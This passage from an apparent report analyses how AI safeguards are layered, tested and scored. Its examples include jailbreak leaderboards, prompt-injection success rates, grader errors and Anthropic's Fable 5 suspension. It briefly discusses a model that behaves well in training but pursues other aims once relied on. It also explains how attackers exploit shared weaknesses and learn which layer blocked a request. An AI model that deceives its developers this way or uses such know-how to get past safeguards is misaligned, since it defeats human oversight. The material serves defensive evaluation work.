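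Any scheme that asks for approval relies on people to read what they approve. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this, and Willison worries that users who see constant requests will start approving everything. Users would probably pay more attention if they got fewer requests, only for actions that are hard to reverse. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, which Tallam and Miller think could become unmanageable in a company with hundreds of tools.

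Limits on actions also don't help when the answer itself is harmful. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it doesn't protect against a user who asks for help with a weapon. It can't stop an attacker's email from making a summary misleading either. A company that wants to prevent these harms still has to use filters or withhold the model.

### Several layers

When no single safeguard is reliable enough, developers can combine several, as OpenAI does with Astra. This is called defence in depth. Safety engineers often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but an accident happens only when the holes line up.

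Suppose three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), a hundredth of what any one layer would miss. This is why combining mediocre safeguards is attractive.

Now suppose that 1% of attacks defeat all three layers through a shared weakness, perhaps because the layers are classifiers whose developers trained them on the same examples. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it must miss about 9.1% of the attacks that don't use the shared weakness. The share that gets through all three is:

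0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%

This is more than ten times the figure for independent layers, although each layer performs just as well as before when tested alone. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 66% chance of success, compared with 10% if the layers failed independently. The three layers would protect no better than the single 99% filter described at the start.

The shared weakness also changes which extra layer is worth adding.

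| Fourth layer | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 1.07% |
| Misses 10%, including the shared weakness | 1.01% |
| Misses 50%, independently of the others | 0.54% |
| Misses 10%, independently of the others | 0.11% |

Adding a safeguard that misses half of all attacks can help more than adding one that misses only a tenth, if it catches more of the attacks that existing safeguards miss. This is a good reason to combine a filter with limits on an agent's permissions instead of adding a second filter. An attacker might find wording that gets past both filters, but wording alone won't give an agent access to a bank account it isn't connected to.

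Even 1.07% may be too optimistic, because it is calculated as if attackers run into the shared weakness by chance. An adaptive attacker looks for the weakness, and once they find it, all three layers miss every attack that uses it.

Layered safeguards are also easier to get past if attackers can work on each layer separately. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. An operator that reveals which layer blocked a request gives attackers the same kind of information. Giving every blocked request the same reply makes attacks harder, but honest users then learn less about what went wrong.

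### Do AI safety methods share their weaknesses?

The model itself may sometimes be the adversary, for example if it behaves well in training but pursues other aims once people rely on it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment methods, which are meant to make models behave as intended, would fail together. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is still 10%, ten times that of a single method that fails 1% of the time.

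They compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three of the cheapest methods had nearly all their weaknesses in common:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces some or all of the human ratings with another model's.
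- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

All three methods depend on answers being much easier to judge than to produce. If that stops being true as models improve, all three could fail at the same time. They might also all fail if a model learned early in its training to pretend to share its developers' aims.

The methods that avoided most of these weaknesses tended to cost more or produce less capable models, so companies have less reason to use them. But Dung and Mai also found a promising pair of methods, debate and representation engineering, each of which covers most of the other's weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that was only pretending. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.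 Both methods could still fail if a model applied what it had learned to new situations in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai based these conclusions on their own reading of the research and call the analysis exploratory. Their table records whether a condition could plausibly defeat a method, not how likely it is to do so. Two methods that share five weaknesses might therefore fail together less often than two that share only one, if all five are unlikely. The analysis still gives developers a reason to ask how a new method fails before adding it to the ones they have.

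### When more guards make a place less secure

Extra layers can do active harm, according to the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, published in 2004, Sagan warned that this could increase the danger. He gave three reasons:

- One of the extra guards might secretly be working with the terrorists.
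- Guards may make less effort when they expect others to do the job, which he called social shirking.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks.

The first of these follows the same formula as repeated attempts, but here each added guard raises the defender's risk. If each guard has a 1% chance of being a traitor, a force of ten has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one. The last is risk compensation, which researchers have looked for among drivers.

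Sagan illustrated shirking with a numerical model, which Bunn (2004) recalculated with different assumptions in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. A single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. In Sagan's version, each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought a proportional reduction was more plausible, and tried 15% and 5% per additional guard. The table shows the chance that at least one guard stops the attack, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

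| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15% each | Bunn: minus 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, security is best with two guards and disappears with six. With a 5% reduction, adding guards keeps improving security. The disagreement is entirely about how much people shirk, and Bunn notes there were no public data on this. He adds that Sagan left out some advantages of larger forces. Guards who expect to win are less likely to run away, and a site with enough staff can require two people for every critical task. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among 20 probably would not be.

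Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation from Sagan's three ideas, and the results supported two of them. In the simulation, traitors could make a larger guard force less secure, and shirking made that problem worse. This shows that Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but the simulation started from his assumptions, so it can't show how real guards behave.

An extra software safeguard is more like a guard who could turn traitor than one who slacks off because other guards are on duty. A filter's miss rate stays the same when an engineer installs a second filter, although a human reviewer who knows that three filters have already passed a message may read it less carefully. But suppose a company adds an AI monitor to watch its agent, and gives the monitor access to the same private files and the power to send emails. An attacker can now steal the files by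 deceiving either one. If the monitor can only block actions, deceiving it achieves nothing unless the attacker also deceives the agent. An extra layer is therefore much safer when it can block actions but can't take them, though a faulty one could still block legitimate work.

Bunn recommended settling the argument with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already carried out, and having independent teams design them. AI developers can likewise attack a whole system with and without each layer, since testing the parts separately can miss weaknesses in how they connect. Peters-Gill and colleagues found such a weakness in CaMeL. Every agent in their test had its own protection, but when one passed text from an untrusted source to another, the second could treat it as an instruction from its user. All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL worked this way. When the researchers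 made the agents send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, none of the attacks in the test succeeded.

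## How is the strength of a safeguard measured?

The most direct way to measure a safeguard is to attack it. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Testers often report the attack success rate, the share of attacks or attack targets for which the safeguard fails. The result depends heavily on how they run the test. VentureBeat compared how companies measured resistance to prompt injection in documents from spring 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 in four settings, including coding and web browsing, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in one, and Google published no such test for its Gemini 3 models, so nobody could use those documents to rank the three companies.

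### Five steps for testing a safeguard

The AI Security Institute published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* to make such tests more alike. Its five principles are steps taken in order.

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The company's rules forbid help with chemical weapons. The Institute recommends turning such a rule into a requirement and naming the attackers it covers. The company writes that a person with no training in chemistry, $5,000 and a month to spare must not be able to find a jailbreak that reliably gets this help.
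2. List the safeguards. The company trains the model to refuse and adds a classifier. It also verifies each customer's phone number, and it employs two engineers to deal with newly reported jailbreaks.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough. The company runs 300 attacks from a public collection, and none succeeds. It also hires an outside firm, whose testers find a reliable jailbreak after 31 hours.
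4. Plan to test again, because new jailbreaks can defeat a safeguard that used to work. The company will repeat its 300 attacks every three months and bring the outside firm back once a year.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Here they aren't. A month is much longer than 31 hours, so the company would have to show that an untrained person could not have done what the testers did. It decides to repair the weakness and go back to step 3.

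The outcome depends on the requirement the company sets in the first step. If it had required its safeguards to hold for only ten hours, the same evidence would have been enough. A company can therefore pass its own evaluation by setting a weak requirement, and outsiders can notice this only if it publishes the requirement along with the result. The AI Security Institute sees value in showing the whole justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version without the sensitive details.

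The Institute's summary of the steps covers only misuse, so a company that followed it literally could meet every requirement by blocking almost everything. The chemistry company should add a second requirement, such as blocking no more than 1% of teachers' questions.

### What the common measures show and hide

An attack success rate means little until one knows what the testers counted. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou describes public contests in which people attacked AI agents from ten companies. The attack success rate was 100%, but there was only one violation for every 25 chats (4%). The first figure is apparently the share of agents that somebody managed to break, while the second is the rate of violations per chat. Someone choosing an agent for a bank would care about the first, because a thief may need only one success. The second is a better guide to how much effort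 the thief would need.

Testers can also measure effort directly, in money or in hours of expert work. Davies (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A single success rate for the whole model would hide that difference. But the hours depend on who does the work, and they measure only the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. If that person spends five hours and shares the jailbreak with 99 others, the average is three minutes per person.

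Breadth is the range of harmful requests for which a jailbreak works. It matters most for long projects, where an attacker needs many answers and a jailbreak that works for only one question may be of little use. It matters less when one answer is enough. For example, a safeguard with no universal jailbreaks could still have hundreds of narrow ones that each help somebody commit fraud.

None of these measures includes false alarms. A false alarm rate does, but it depends on which harmless requests the testers choose. Suppose the chemistry company tests the assistant on 1,000 harmless requests. The assistant blocks two of the 950 that are homework questions and 20 of the 50 that come from toxicologists and pest controllers. The overall rate is 2.2%, which sounds tolerable, but the rate for toxicologists and pest controllers is 40%.

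### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the nonprofit research group FAR.AI attacked models from four companies in the same way. The group combined 67 known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

They also prepared 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals, with 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests chosen because they had little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were plainly harmful.

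Trying every attack with every request on all four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area. They kept the attacks that worked on at least half, tried them on 24 more requests, and then tried the remaining attacks on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in an area.

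| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. Both kinds of attack did best in the same areas, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The random search shows how well a model resists an attacker who has the tools but little idea which of them work.

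The dollar figures cover only what the companies charge for using their models, not wages, the work of building the attack software, or the cost of replacing any accounts that a company closes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, explains that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one.

The cost estimates also depend on how they are calculated. The headline figures are averages over all the jailbreaks found, although an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops at the first reliable jailbreak, adjusting for near-duplicate jailbreaks. This cost ranged from $102 to $206 for Grok across the four areas where random search had broken it, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

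The models rank in the same order in both estimates, but the areas do not. FAR.AI's announcement names cyber as Grok's weakest area, at $24, while in the second estimate cyber is the most expensive of the four, at $206. The figures are therefore good evidence that Grok was easier to break than Fable, but poor evidence about where Grok most needed repair.

### What it means that two models held

None of the 1,500 attacks became a universal jailbreak in any area against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models "held" in that sense, but they did not necessarily refuse every harmful request. An attack that worked on a third of the requests would probably have dropped out in the first round, and even one that worked on 70% would not have counted as universal.

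The result also provides little evidence about adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that these attacks can work particularly well against the strongest models. FAR.AI calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

The two models that broke may also be less dangerous than they appear from the numbers. The researchers checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct or helped a person do more than other tools would. However, they cite recent research suggesting that capable models remain capable when jailbroken, so it would be unwise to rely on the answers being wrong.

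FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard alongside the leaderboard. A model meets it if people can't reliably use any known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested to get detailed help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Such a model can still be insecure, but a model that fails the standard is open to attacks that other companies already block.

The standard is feasible because it is set by safeguards that someone has already put in place. It also meets Demsetz's demand that critics name a real alternative. If a company says its weak safeguard is the best anyone could do, FAR.AI can point to two models that did better in the same test.

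The comparison doesn't include false alarms from the safeguards on Fable 5. Before concluding that another company should copy them, one would want to know how many harmless requests they block. Anthropic's figure of blocks in under 5% of sessions doesn't show that.

### The rule of three

Finding no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which that chance is only 5%. When *n* is large, it is very close to:

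upper bound = 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The chemistry company saw no failures in 300 trials, so its upper bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were 1%, 300 trials would produce no failures only about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%). A single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

Showing that a failure is very rare takes many trials. The company would need 3,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%, and three million to lower it to one in a million. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high if attackers can keep trying.

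Timm and colleagues used the rule to get their figure of $14,000. None of the 1,000 random attacks on Fable 5 was a universal jailbreak, so they could be 95% confident that universal jailbreaks made up no more than about 0.3% of the combinations they could have drawn. Someone searching at random would therefore have to try at least 333 combinations on average, and the researchers calculated the cost of such a search. But the 67 techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. If only 0.03% of those worked, there would still be 30,000 universal jailbreaks, and the test would have had about a 74% chance of missing them all.

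The bound also applies only to attacks like those tested. The chemistry company took its 300 attacks from a public collection, while the outside firm invented its own jailbreak. So the safeguard may stop more than 99% of attacks like those in the collection and still fail almost every time against the firm's jailbreak.

Similar trials also provide less evidence. Suppose the 300 trials consist of ten techniques, each used with 30 questions. If a technique that fails with one question usually fails with the others, the company has effectively run only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the share of techniques that work is then about 26%.

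### Gray Swan's tracker

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models do on 17 safety benchmarks, 12 of which it had developed with the chip maker Nvidia. The tracker launched with reports on 78 models. The company's researchers write the tests, run new models on them and publish the results. They keep the test items private so that developers don't end up training new models on them. This makes the scores harder to inflate, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether each item is fair.

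Many of the attacks come from public contests. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has held 19 contests covering 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking.

Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of attempts on the chemical test and 2.9% on the biological one, and Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% and 6.2%. A model with rates like these could still withstand a test like FAR.AI's, because scattered failures don't mean that any single jailbreak works on three-quarters of requests.

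The differences are much larger for prompt injection. iAfrica, summarising a report by the news site TechCrunch, gives the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the result for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The last column shows each figure converted to a success rate for a single attack.

| Model | At least one success in 15 attacks | Rate per attack, if attacks are independent |
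|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.155% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 0.17% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17.4% |

The conversion runs the formula for repeated attempts backwards. If Gemini 4 Argon resists all 15 attacks 97.7% of the time, and each attack has the same independent chance of failing, that chance is the fifteenth root of 0.977:

rate per attack = 1 − 0.977^(1/15) = 0.155%

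Argon fails against about one attack in 645. The choice of measure affects how far apart the models seem. Nemotron is about 112 times as likely as Argon to fail against a single attack, but only about 41 times as likely to fail at least once in 15 attacks. The ratio is smaller over 15 attacks because the chance of failing at least once cannot exceed 100%.

### Why the conversion may be wrong

According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the 15 attacks on each target were all different. Different attacks can still succeed or fail together, though. Suppose every attack works on 2.3% of the tasks in the test and no attack works on the rest. The chance of at least one success in 15 attacks would still be 2.3%, but so would the success rate for a single attack.

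At the other extreme, no two attacks work on the same task, and the average rate per attack is 2.3% ÷ 15, or 0.153%. The true average must lie between 0.153% and 2.3%, so assuming independence gives almost the lowest possible rate, which makes the safeguard look nearly as strong as it could.

Tests that measured both rates suggest that assuming attempts are independent makes models look safer than they are. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Converting the 15-attempt rate gives only 0.13% per attempt. For Opus 4.8, the measured rates were 0.5% and 5.5%, and the conversion gives 0.38%.

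The error grows with more attempts, and it can also be in the opposite direction. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Extrapolating from 4.7% as if attempts were independent gives 38% within ten and 99% within 100, which overestimates a persistent attacker's success. Some targets were apparently much harder to break than others, so the attackers soon broke the easy ones and were left with the rest.

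Attackers differ, as targets do. For one group of 26 models, Gray Swan counts 4,508 people who made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, almost anyone who made 200 would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people did. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries. Even so, those 1,179 people averaged 133 successful attempts each, which suggests that skill mattered a great deal.

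It is therefore safer to publish measured rates for one, ten and 100 attempts than to calculate one from another.

### Fixed tests and adaptive ones

A fixed test uses the same attacks on every model, so a difference in scores can't be due to one model having faced a better attacker. It is easy to repeat and useful for checking whether an update has damaged a safeguard, as the chemistry company plans to do every three months. But developers can train a model to resist familiar attacks without making it much better at resisting new ones.

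An experiment by Cisco shows how much the form of the test matters. Its researchers attacked 15 models with both single messages and longer conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Here are the success rates for four of the models.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
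| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 against attacks in a single message but clearly worse against attacks spread over a conversation. Amazon's Nova Micro was the weakest of the four models against single messages and the second weakest in conversations. Results also depended on the model's settings. Attacks in conversations succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88.3% of the time, but 43.5% of the time when it reasoned before answering. A company that reads a published score should therefore check that the testers used the model the way the company plans to use it.

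Public contests come closer to real attacks because people can see what fails and try something else. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, says these contests offer a unique way to assess how secure systems are under pressure from attackers. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people tried to take over AI agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model resisted every attack.

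Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare. Attacks on a model may have a low success rate because its safeguards are strong, or because the best contestants spent their time on another model. A prize may also attract less skilled attackers than the chance to steal from a bank account would. It makes sense for a company to use fixed tests to track changes and adaptive tests to look for weaknesses that the fixed tests don't cover.

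Neither kind measures how much harm a safeguard prevents among real users. Bengio and colleagues write that important gaps remain in the evidence on this, partly because developers change their models so fast that it is difficult to test safeguards under realistic conditions.

### When a program marks the answers

Nobody can read several hundred thousand answers, so testers usually have another AI model decide which attacks succeeded. This grader also misclassifies some answers. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini score each answer on how fully it complied, how relevant it was, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An attack counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough.

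Five members of FAR.AI's red team then judged 600 of the answers, and the researchers rechecked every case where these judgments differed from the grader's. The grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Requiring three high scores probably explains much of this difference, because it makes false alarms rarer and misses more common.

Such errors affect strong and weak models differently. The table applies the two error rates to three invented models.

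| True success rate of attacks | Rate the grader would record |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 2.4% |

The grader makes the weak model look better than it is and the strong model look worse. For the strongest model, almost every recorded success is a false alarm, just as most of a filter's flags are wrong when harmful requests are rare. FAR.AI's check included 100 answers from GPT-5.5. The grader had marked two as successes and 98 as failures, but the reviewers found no successes. People should therefore check by hand every success the grader reports against a strong model, which is practical because there are few.

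The grader's misses also affect what counts as a universal jailbreak. If it misses 23.6% of successes, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded at 75%. In biology, where it missed a third, even an attack that always worked would be recorded at only about 67%. This might help explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. But the expert's attacks on an older model, Grok 4.3, produced ten in biology, so the misses can't be the whole explanation and must be more common for some attacks than for others.

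Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the errors were similar enough across models not to change the ranking. That argument is convincing for a difference as large as 385 to zero, but it would be much less so for two models with success rates of 2% and 3%.

### Who runs the tests

A company that tests its own safeguards has a reason to prefer good results, but outside testers have interests too. Cisco, for example, sells security products, and its researchers concluded from their tests that customers need protection outside the model. Their figures may still be right, but this conflict of interest is a reason to look for similar results from testers who don't sell security products.

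Gray Swan also sells AI developers private tests, which it describes in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* as "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". A company in that position might hesitate to embarrass its clients. To guard against this, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, keeps control over what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the benchmarks, yet Gray Swan published the figure of 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron, which suggests that this independence is real. The day after the launch, Gray Swan also added prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If the label means that Gray Swan supplied some of that version's protection, Gray Swan is now also evaluating its own work.

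Cooperation with developers helps because they can give testers early access and fix the problems testers find. The paper on the contest with 272,000 attacks, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes. FAR.AI showed its full results to the leading companies before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards.

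It can also stop results from reaching the public. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements prevent researchers from publishing the weaknesses they find, and that companies have reasons to play down how serious the weaknesses are. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release.

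Published results can make safeguards look stronger than they are when testers need the developer's permission to publish. Suppose five firms test a model privately and one finds a universal jailbreak. The developer may allow the four favorable reports and block the fifth, so the public never learns of the jailbreak. If the developer announced every outside test before it began, readers could at least notice that a report was missing.

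## What should follow when one hole is found in a safeguard?

Contests and outside tests keep revealing new ways past the safeguards on AI models. When a hole is found, a company can leave it open, fix it while people keep using the model, or withdraw the model until it is fixed. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models over a hole that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic and other companies then began drafting scales for grading such failures.

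### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released a model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders as Mythos 5.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models. |
| 12 June | The government applies export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users. |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
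| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5. |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic is an interested party, since it wanted its product back on sale and a serious hole would have damaged its reputation. By this account, the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

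The order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including all American users. The order therefore had the same effect as a filter with a huge number of false alarms.

Satter reported for Reuters in *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) that the government gave the order over "alleged national security concerns". His article also reports that on 22 June, the same month, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both cyberattacks and defences within months.

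There is a good case for the government's caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. On 12 June officials knew that one part of the safeguards had failed, but may not have known how much further the failure went.

The form of the order is harder to defend. Excluding foreigners would not have closed the hole in the safeguard, because a hole is as useful to an American thief as to a foreign one. The order makes more sense if officials were mainly afraid of foreign spies.

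### Was the hole serious?

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic added that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so people should expect minor ones.

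If this is right, the bypass did little harm, because people could already get the same help elsewhere. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained, not what a more determined person could have obtained with the same method on harder targets. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it ran the comparison. A weaker model will find a flaw more easily if testers show it the faulty code than if it has to search a whole program, as an attacker would.

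Anthropic reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the order, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon later joined Anthropic in drafting a scale for grading jailbreaks. This suggests the two companies were on good terms, but not that Amazon shared Anthropic's view of its finding.

Further evidence came from outside both companies and the government. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced on 29 July that FAR.AI had searched for universal jailbreaks on Fable 5 and found none. But Anthropic had already strengthened the safeguards by then, so the result is weaker evidence about the version the government suspended.

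### The safety margin

Anthropic's main explanation for the bypass is that Fable's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A follow-up post by Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
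| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
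| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying past attacks | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

A margin can make a jailbreak less harmful without making it harder to find. For example, a classifier might score requests from 0 to 100, where those scoring 80 or more are harmful and those scoring 50 to 79 are probably harmless. Suppose an attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 25 points.

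| Request | Score | Disguised score | Blocking starts at 80 | Blocking starts at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably harmless | 60 | 35 | Never blocked | The disguise gets it through |
| Harmful | 90 | 65 | The disguise gets it through | Blocked even when disguised |

With the lower threshold, the attacker still gets past the safeguard, but only with requests that are probably harmless. To get a harmful answer, they would need a disguise that lowered the score by more than 30 points. The lower threshold also blocks ordinary requests that score between 50 and 79. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it knew this would frustrate people.

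Anthropic classes all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by 30 June as minor, meaning that they reach only the margin or sometimes ambiguous requests just beyond it. This fits most of what Amazon found, since other models could find the same flaws. Whether the exploit demonstration was minor is less clear, because writing exploits is on Anthropic's own list of high-risk activities. That bypass seems to have reached something the classifiers were supposed to block for good reason, even if other models could do it too.

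Requests that come with a jailbreak may also be riskier than "probably harmless" suggests. Most people who ask an AI model to scan a public website mean no harm. Someone who first spends hours getting past a filter is more likely to be an attacker, although they may be a researcher or a frustrated engineer. And several low-risk answers can be combined into an attack, for example if one identifies a company's systems and another finds a flaw in them.

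A larger margin also gives outsiders more blocks to get past. If a government treats every bypass as a reason to suspend a model, a company has an incentive to narrow the margin, which would leave fewer minor holes to report but make each remaining hole more dangerous.

### What the repair achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The change also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many, so outsiders can't calculate how much the change affected its users.

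The 99% figure comes from a fixed test of one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against someone who changed the technique to get around the repair.

If the bypass was as harmless as Anthropic says, the repair may have added false alarms while preventing almost no harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. A user could get the same help there after seeing a short notice, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The repair makes more sense if Anthropic thought the technique might eventually lead to something worse, or if fixing the bypass was the quickest way to get the controls lifted.

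### How much one hole reveals

Finding a hole should change people's opinion of a safeguard only if a weak safeguard is much more likely than a strong one to have a hole of that kind. Here are some invented probabilities that someone finds a hole in the first week after release.

| Discovery | If the safeguard is strong | If it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A minor jailbreak | 90% | 99% |
| A universal jailbreak | 2% | 60% |

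Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a safeguard is weak should raise that estimate to only about 22% after hearing of a minor jailbreak, but to 88% after hearing of a universal one. When nearly every safeguard has minor holes, finding one is almost no evidence about which safeguards are good.

The trouble is that the first report may not show which kind of hole it is. A government can then justify a suspension as a way to buy time. Let *q* be the probability that the hole is serious, *H* the harm per day that a suspension would prevent if it is, and *V* the value that users lose each day. On average, the suspension does more good than harm when:

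*q* × *H* > *V*

If the model is worth $20 million a day to its users and a serious hole would cause $400 million of damage a day, a suspension is worthwhile if *q* is above 5%. An official might reasonably estimate *q* at 10%, suspend the model, and restore it as soon as tests lower the estimate to 1%. This reasoning can therefore justify a suspension of a few days but not one of nineteen days.

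*H* should leave out any damage attackers could do with other models. *V* should include the loss to defenders, which was unusually large in this case. The order also stopped organisations from using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems. Some in the United States waited two weeks to get it back, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for others, including partners abroad. Any flaw they would have found and fixed in that time stayed open longer.

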